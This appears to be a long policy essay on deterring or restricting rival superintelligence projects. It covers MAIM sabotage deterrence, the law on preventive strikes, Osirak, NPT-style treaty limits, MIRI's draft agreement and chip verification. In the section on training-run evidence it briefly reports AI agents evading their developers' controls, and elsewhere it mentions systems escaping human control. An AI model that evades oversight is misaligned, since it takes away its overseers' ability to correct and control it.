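To deter a rival, a state has to know what it wants to prevent and notice when it happens. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a single-author review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier AI development, argues that MAIM first fails to meet these requirements. If the red line is fully automated AI research, a rival has to react at the last possible moment. A developer can also approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. And since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, a state can't easily forbid one improvement and allow the other.

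Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the worry that a recursion could be over within weeks, saying it would take months or years under most projections.

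The comparison with the power grid is only partly reassuring. Both governments would know about a national blackout, but the share of research done by AI rises gradually, inside companies that keep the details secret. A Chinese official who treated recursive self-improvement as the red line could not tell from public information how close it was.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a country could make when it can't see a rival's AI progress clearly. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations, although the company wasn't hiding. Arnold also notes that spying to monitor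 a rival's project looks the same as spying to copy it.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage would push states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over activity it can't see in order to get the inspections that would reveal it. A state could avoid this problem by starting with things that are visible from outside, and MIRI suggests chip manufacturing or large concentrations of compute. The state would then be enforcing a limit on AI in general, including much that is harmless, which is close to enforcing a treaty against countries that never joined it.

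### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the think tank RAND doubted in 2025 that the threat was credible. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks covert sabotage would slow a project but not end it, because a developer can resume from a saved copy of the model. In the war games the MIRI author had seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

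Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hardening all of these would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI. This fairly describes today's industry, but a state that expected attacks would start to disperse and protect its compute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

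The RAND researchers also noticed that the threat gives a state little reason to comply. The state loses its AI project whether it gives in or ignores the threat and is attacked, so all it risks by continuing is the wasted investment. A deterrer could fix this by threatening something more valuable than the project, but MIRI warns that such punishment is more likely to escalate than an attack confined to AI.

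Hendrycks and Khoja reply with a weaker claim, that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. They say the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is plausible, but a policy that slows a project somewhat justifies much less risk of war than one that reliably prevents a catastrophe.

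### The danger of escalation

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War from turning nuclear. Each superpower could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by going first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on striking in time. The RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress with near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, and that sabotage can deter even when the victim can't prove who did it. But a victim that doesn't know who did it may blame the wrong country. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty hardware, and a nervous government could mistake such a failure for an attack.

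The fear of total domination may be exaggerated. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that human-level AI is unlikely to let anyone reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons in one strike. The attacker could never rehearse the operation, while the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and move its weapons unpredictably. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government will act on what it believes its rival can do, even if that belief is wrong.

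Some at RAND have since proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose making the American AI industry more resilient to make attacking it less attractive. Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country control. The acceleration in AI research during 2026 makes that assumption harder to rely on, though it also leaves less time to build the visibility that MAIM requires.

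### The law on striking first

Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a bid for superintelligence as self-defence, and argue that the bid itself can count as an act of war. These claims currently have little support in international law.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A government could therefore break the law by publicly promising to bomb data centres, even if it never did so.

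Less severe measures are easier to justify. International law has no general ban on espionage. A cyberattack that only disrupts a computation may violate a state's sovereignty without counting as a use of force, but many lawyers would treat one that destroys equipment much like a bombing. A state may sometimes respond to another state's illegal act with otherwise illegal measures, as long as they don't involve force. But no treaty forbids training a large model, so there is usually no illegal act to respond to.

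Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers read this literally. Others think a state may also act just before an attack, and they usually cite the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

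A pre-emptive attack forestalls an imminent attack, while a preventive attack removes a danger that might grow later. Most of MAIM is preventive, although its supporters often use the word "preemption". A training run is not an armed attack. After it, a government would still have to turn the model into a military advantage and decide to use it, though an intelligence recursion might shorten that process.

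The best legal argument for MAIM relies on a view of imminence put forward by the United States and Britain. They have argued that imminence depends partly on whether a state will get another opportunity to defend itself, and not just on how soon the attack will come. If superintelligence could disable every defence, the last opportunity might come months before any attack. But this argument only addresses when a state may respond to a coming attack, so the state would still need evidence that an attack is coming.

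Loss of control raises a different legal question because the rival state may not intend any harm. Under international law, the doctrine of necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that is its only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Necessity might excuse some interference with a computer that had escaped human control, but it does not excuse aggression.

### Two philosophers on early attacks

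Michael Walzer thought Webster's legal test was too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first when its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. He did not accept a rival's growing power alone as a reason for war, and he rejected the old European practice of fighting to preserve the balance of power.

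Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage partly as a way to preserve a balance of power. They could argue that superintelligence is different from earlier shifts in power, which left the weaker state able to defend itself later. That would strengthen the case against waiting. But a government would still need evidence of hostile intent, and building more capable AI isn't enough to show it, because many developers do so expecting to sell the AI.

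In his 2004 article "Preventive War", David Luban was more willing to consider attacks on distant threats. He reasoned that if an attack is nearly certain, it matters less how far off it is. He still opposed a general permission for preventive war, because two hostile states could each regard the other as a gathering danger. Both would then be entitled to attack, which would give each more reason to fear the other. He made an exception for self-defence against "rogue" states with a record of violence.

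MAIM comes very close to the situation Luban wanted to avoid, since it deliberately permits both rivals to sabotage each other. His exception wouldn't help much, because Washington and Beijing would each say that the other qualified.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

The best-known precedent is Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it shortly before it was due to start operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons with the reactor, and that bombing it after it started would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. By this argument, Israel had to attack before the reactor started, which was a more definite deadline than anyone could give for a training run.

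Israel also had better evidence of Iraq's hostility than the United States and China have of each other's, since Iraq had fought in several wars against Israel and refused to recognise it. But Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had access to its reactor.

Twelve days later the United Nations Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. Resolution 487 called it a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear development and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel, which had not joined the treaty, to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. The Council imposed no sanctions. It would probably not even condemn an American or Chinese attack on a data centre, because both countries have a veto.

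Historians still disagree about whether Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq's nuclear weapons program. The reactor might have produced plutonium, and Iraq had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. Defenders of the attack say the coalition might otherwise have faced a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein. But the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to make any secretly.

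After the attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The political scientist Dan Reiter reported that its nuclear programme grew from about 400 scientists and $400 million to about 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Inspectors discovered the programme's size only after the 1991 war gave them much wider access.

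A government that bombed a data centre could similarly push a rival that had been racing half-heartedly to race in secret. It might also gain less time than the attack on Osirak did, because Osirak was a single reactor that Iraq could not easily replace, whereas a large AI developer spreads its work over several sites and keeps copies of its models. But a delay of a few months may matter more in AI than it did in Iraq's nuclear programme, if the attacker uses it to negotiate.

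### What a training run could prove

A training run could provide some evidence of danger, but outsiders can see little of it. Satellite images can show roughly the largest run a site could support, but not what its chips are doing.

Better evidence would come from inside the company. Test results could show that a model can break into well-defended networks or design weapons. Research records could show that AI systems were choosing experiments and building their successors without human review. Reports of agents evading their developers' controls, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, would support a fear of losing control. If Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators worked, some of this evidence would become public, and foreign governments would read it.

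None of this evidence would show that a government intended to attack. To judge intent, a rival would look at military contracts, plans for using the model, and what leaders say. Chinese officials could quote American calls for "as large of a lead as possible". Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's remark that a temporary lead could become a durable one, as evidence that companies expect a recursion to bring dominance. These are reasons for China to worry, but wanting to stay ahead is not the same as planning to destroy or subjugate another country.

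The case for interference is strongest when a system has already escaped its developers and is attacking others. A foreign government could then point to actual harm, and might have the developer's consent to help stop the system. The case is much weaker for an ordinary training run that may produce a dangerous model, and weaker still if the government that wants to attack is running a similar one, since it helped create the danger it cites.

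### How a leading state could show restraint

A state whose rivals might attack because they fear domination can try to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering how the rival might earn some trust.

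A country's promise is hard to believe because the country may change. A penalty for breaking the promise that seems large today might not deter a government that AI had made far richer and stronger. Leaders may also change their minds or lose office to people with other aims.

Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't solve this, because an aggressive government would make it as willingly as a peaceful one to avoid an attack while it builds up its power. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it exceeds what an aggressive government would expect to gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation probably wouldn't be a large enough penalty. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and the countries that America dominated could do little to retaliate.

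Patell and Guest still think that modest measures could help, since rivals don't know whether AI will allow such domination, whether the United States will get there first, or whether it would use its power that way. If Beijing put each of these at 50%, for illustration, it would see a one in eight chance of disaster. If American policy persuaded it to lower the last figure to 20%, the chance would fall to one in twenty, which might be too low to risk a war over.

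Their nearer-term measures include stronger congressional control over first strikes, closer oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close.

Patell and Guest also consider a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to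 this today.

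## Treaty limits that would bind every party

Under MAIM, each country could keep building the same kind of AI it threatens to destroy in the other. A treaty could instead hold every member to the same limit on AI work, but no such treaty exists. The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, through which a few countries with nuclear weapons got almost all the others to do without them.

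### The nuclear bargain

The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear work.

Washington and Moscow at first offered other countries little in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that the two had agreed by the end of 1966 to stop the spread of these weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within ten years, so the superpowers needed their signatures. The final text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore obliges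 members to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member must also "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. This bound the five nuclear powers too, but their duty was much vaguer than the one they set for everyone else and had no deadline.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it banned new nuclear powers while the existing ones went on building weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, the year India tested five nuclear devices. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so the case also shows the risk of sharing technology.

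The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them, but only nine have them. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The nuclear powers have kept their promise to share civilian technology better than their promise to disarm. But in 2008 the main supplier countries, at American urging, agreed to sell civilian technology to India, which gave India much of the treaty's reward without requiring it to give up nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to limits. None of the five has disarmed, China is building more weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals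 expired in February 2026.

Most members stayed anyway, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, whatever the United States does with its arsenal. Many members also rely on an ally's weapons for protection. After India's 1974 test, most nuclear suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments from their customers. An unfair treaty can evidently last long if most of its members prefer it to having no treaty.

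### Where AI is different

A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate because the same model often has both uses, so a developer that gave up the most dangerous models would often be giving up its best product.

Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over. The American government has so far restrained these companies with an export law and a voluntary accord. To comply with a treaty, it would need a domestic statute that binds them.

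Verification is probably the largest difference between nuclear and AI treaties. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, a figure that has barely changed in decades. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

AI is easier to limit by treaty in one respect. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a ban on it could apply equally to every party from the first day.

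### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager used a mathematical model to ask whether a bargain like the NPT's could prevent an AI race. In the model, two countries compete over many periods, and one starts with a lead in discoveries. In each period, each country decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", which ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Until then, each country benefits from what it knows, and benefits more if its rival doesn't know it.

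Under one hypothetical pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to race because it could win, while a leader that is far ahead may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself because the laggard is no threat. In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, and the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. The pact then works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries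 ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would stop sharing.

When Stafford and Trager made losing a quarter as harmful, no gap between the leader and the laggard prevented a race. The laggard would have given in, but the leader no longer had enough reason to share. High stakes, usually cited as a reason to race, can therefore make a deal possible. The narrow range of gaps that prevent a race does not appear in every case. If the everyday benefits of AI are small enough, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, and if they are large enough, nothing does.

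Paying the laggard in cash to stop racing would often fail. The gap would grow until the leader had nothing to fear and stopped paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. For some parameter values, the deal holds even when one side can't see whether the other is cheating.

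Nobody can measure the American lead in the model's units, so the model can't show whether a seven-month lead is too large or too small. It does suggest a risk in seeking the largest possible lead, because a leader far enough ahead may lose interest in any deal. Stafford and Trager count relaxing export controls as a form of sharing. By that standard the United States shared older technology when it allowed H200 sales to China, but it asked for a 25% fee instead of restraint.

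The pact restrains only the laggard. The leader goes on to build transformative AI and, under the model's assumptions, benefits from it. If the finished system might escape control, one developer working without a rival is probably safer than two racing each other, but the laggard's survival would still depend on the leader's competence. A country worried about that would want a limit on the leader too.

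### A draft agreement to halt the race

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last for decades. It corresponds to a full pause, the most ambitious of Amodei's four levels of global coordination.

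Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the draft states its limits in numbers:

- Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about three times that for V3.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- Further training of models that already exist could not exceed 10^23 operations.

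Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, and a technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

To enforce these limits, members would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. The American rule on rented chips has a higher threshold of 758 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, then check what they were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared computations. If the inspectors couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch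 them off.

The draft also restricts research, which its authors concede is "normally a bad idea". By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so a limit on compute alone would soon have little effect. Members would ban or monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across many small sites, and on better AI chips.

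The United States and China would both accept the ceiling. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, a benefit to China that Amodei's plan doesn't offer. Such approvals are hard to reconcile with today's American controls. Both governments would still have to agree to sales of chipmaking machines.

### Could anyone check?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that treaty members could probably monitor chips they know about and track new ones, because so few companies make them. Finding hidden chips would be harder. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If a government were actively hiding a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.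 The 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection rests on one public analysis, though, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only training runs above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The table shows roughly how long hidden chips would take to reach each limit, assuming, as MIRI does, that they do 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed.

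| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |

A site that satellites could easily miss would exceed MIRI's limit in under two weeks. A limit of 10^27 operations would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow training runs more than 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The danger is that a cheat could go far past MIRI's limit before anyone noticed. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, a hundred times what V3 took. Merely crossing the limit would not be a disaster, since anyone can already download a model as large as V3.

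*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the chip-based mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty need more research or are still speculative. Such technology might eventually help, but for some years a treaty would depend on people inside data centres to verify compliance.

Research is even easier to hide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known technique would find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would have to monitor the researchers through interviews, auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. This is conceivable while perhaps tens of thousands of people can do the research. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of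 its former level. But as AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it.

Under the draft, inspecting a suspected secret site would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block a search on its own territory. Better technology wouldn't fix this gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse such inspections, although nobody has ever demanded one. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their own spies, but inspections would be weakest between the two members that most need them.

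Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact doesn't need trust if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. American and Soviet inspectors gave both sides that confidence about missiles. But a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two huge arsenals, whereas one hidden project might be enough to build superintelligence. An AI treaty would therefore need better detection than the missile treaties did, but its detection of small sites would probably be worse.

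### Countries that refuse to join

Members would first put pressure on non-members through trade. They would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the main processors in modern phones and laptops. These restrictions would be much broader than American controls on China.

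Article XII of the draft would let a member use force against a country if there were credible evidence that the country was working towards superintelligence. The member could sabotage the country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It should normally try sanctions first, do no more than necessary, and state publicly what would make it stop. It could not take territory, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

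The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under its terms, a country that never signed could face an air strike for training a model the size of DeepSeek's. The requirement of necessity should rule that out, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether a strike was necessary.

Members would have agreed to this use of force in advance, so it would not simply be unilateral when used against them, but it mostly would be against a country outside the treaty. A treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't accepted it, and the United Nations Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. Members attacking such a country would therefore have to claim self-defence, which is difficult to justify for a preventive attack. One member could also act alone, with the attack reviewed afterwards by a council consisting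 at first of the United States and China. Since that council decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding against its own attack.

The clause still improves on MAIM, because the attacker would itself have given up the work it was attacking. That largely answers the objections from equal application and standing, but it doesn't give the attacker authority over a country that never consented. Requiring a large majority of members to approve an attack beforehand would make the use of force less unilateral but slower.

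Nuclear powers have managed without such a clause. The NPT gave nobody a right to attack India, Pakistan or Israel, which built nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues reply that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war, so the world can't tolerate even one exception. That reply is serious if they are right about the danger. But governments that doubt the danger are the most likely to stay out, and they would face force because of a prediction they reject.

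Leaving would also be hard. An NPT member can withdraw with three months' notice, but under the draft, a departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards.

### How long the option will last

If governments decide in a few years that they want such limits, they may no longer be able to impose them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this could happen. Chips could spread to too many places, or developers could learn to train large models across many small sites. Companies could become powerful enough to block restrictions, or a war could end talks between Washington and Beijing.

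A fixed compute limit restricts AI capabilities less as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If so, a limit of 10^24 operations set in November 2025 would, a year later, have allowed models as capable as those that needed between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 operations when it was set.

Training a dangerous model would be the hardest change to reverse. The training may take 10,000 chips or more, but running the model takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used even small groups of chips.

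Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could greatly speed up the development of more dangerous ones. By that standard, part of the window may already have closed. The MIRI draft allows continued use of existing models because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Amodei warned that AI was already speeding up its own development.

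Nobody knows how to recognise a point of no return in advance, so Barnett gives no date for one and recommends acting early. Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips, put tamper-resistant location checks in new ones, make developers report what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals. Without a date, the same argument can justify haste in any year, but most of these steps are cheap and would also help to enforce much milder rules.

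Current American policy prepares poorly for a treaty, judging by two of Barnett's other recommendations. Barnett wants chipmaking to stay concentrated in a few places. Controls on chipmaking machines help with that, but controls on chips may work against it. Barnett would also rather small buyers rented computing power than owned chips, because rented chips stay in large data centres that inspectors could find. But the United States now restricts renting to Chinese companies abroad while licensing sales of chips to companies in China.

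### Power, lost benefits and a frozen ranking

The draft treaty would give two governments great power over everyone else's AI. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Governments would also monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse this, but argue that a race would be worse because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't justify putting so few people in charge of the treaty. Other members could be given a vote on amendments without raising the limit on training.

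A halt would also delay any advances in medicine and science that better AI could bring, and some people would die waiting for them. Existing models and narrow medical systems would make up for only some of that loss. The authors think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the delay. They favour preparing for a long halt because nobody knows how long safety research will take. They say leaders could end it early, but either Washington or Beijing could veto a higher limit, so a halt might continue after most governments wanted to end it.

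China's main objection is that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance" (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). China's Commerce Ministry has accused Washington of "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

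An equal ceiling would leave American companies with better existing models and far more chips to run them on. But it would stop their lead from growing and make it easier for China to buy chips. For a country that is behind and expects to stay behind, this could be better than continuing to race. President Xi has also warned that humans could lose control of AI, so the two governments share at least some of the fear that the draft depends on. That may not be enough to produce a deal. Common Dreams also quotes Chang Jun Yan, a military scholar in Singapore, who told the BBC that a deal would be "next to impossible".

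The objection is harder to answer when it comes from India, Brazil or France. The treaty would keep them behind the two countries that ran it, without even the NPT's vague promise that the privileged members would one day give up their advantage. Most countries might still join, as most joined the NPT, because they would be safer if nobody built superintelligence. A government that thought the danger exaggerated would have much the same reasons to refuse as India had in 1968, but refusing could now expose it to attack.

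## Is there a race, and does holding a rival back make it safer?

Many people who want to restrict Chinese AI believe that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence for this is weaker than they usually suggest. Even if there is a race, slowing one side may not make it safer. Several mathematical models of such races give conflicting results on this question.

### What China is doing

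In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A country could do that without trying to build superintelligence, and China's later plans focus mostly on using AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

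Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American companies, however, are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

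Low spending could reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest. The government's choices are better evidence. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Beijing also blocked most purchases of Nvidia's H200 in early 2026. A government that expected the next few years to decide who dominates the world would probably have wanted the chips. Beijing has since partly lifted the block, so its view may be changing.

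In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Moonshot even lets anyone download Kimi K3. President Xi's warning about losing control of AI and the planned hotline with Washington also suggest some caution. But warnings are easy to give, and the country that is behind has an obvious reason to recommend caution to the one ahead.

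The public evidence suggests that Chinese companies are racing to keep up with American ones, and that the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry but has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first. A secret Chinese programme could still exist without appearing in these plans.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the worry. If American companies paused, Chinese ones could overtake them in the ordinary course of business, whatever Beijing intended. But Beijing's intentions are central to the claim that America must hurry because China is bent on domination. The American government talks much more openly about a race than Beijing does. The first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan says that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance". Rendall and colleagues note that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed H200 sales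 to China.

### How companies sold the race in Washington

In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, Wang co-wrote the paper that proposed MAIM to deter such contests. Transformer presents the advertisement as part of a long campaign by American technology companies, which have used competition with China to argue for military contracts, public investment and lighter regulation.

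In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it sent the government for the Action Plan, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

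Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark fits how people have used the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep chips from China. The former White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell China chips. A government that agrees there is a race therefore still knows very little about what to do until someone defines winning.

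Transformer also has interests here, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also supported think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls. The companies' motives are a reason to check their claims about China, but they are not evidence that the claims are false, and some of the people making those claims are probably sincere.

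### Talk that could start a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race for decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction" that could come true. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that America means to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate them, they may decide they have to build it before America does. Rendall and colleagues share this fear.

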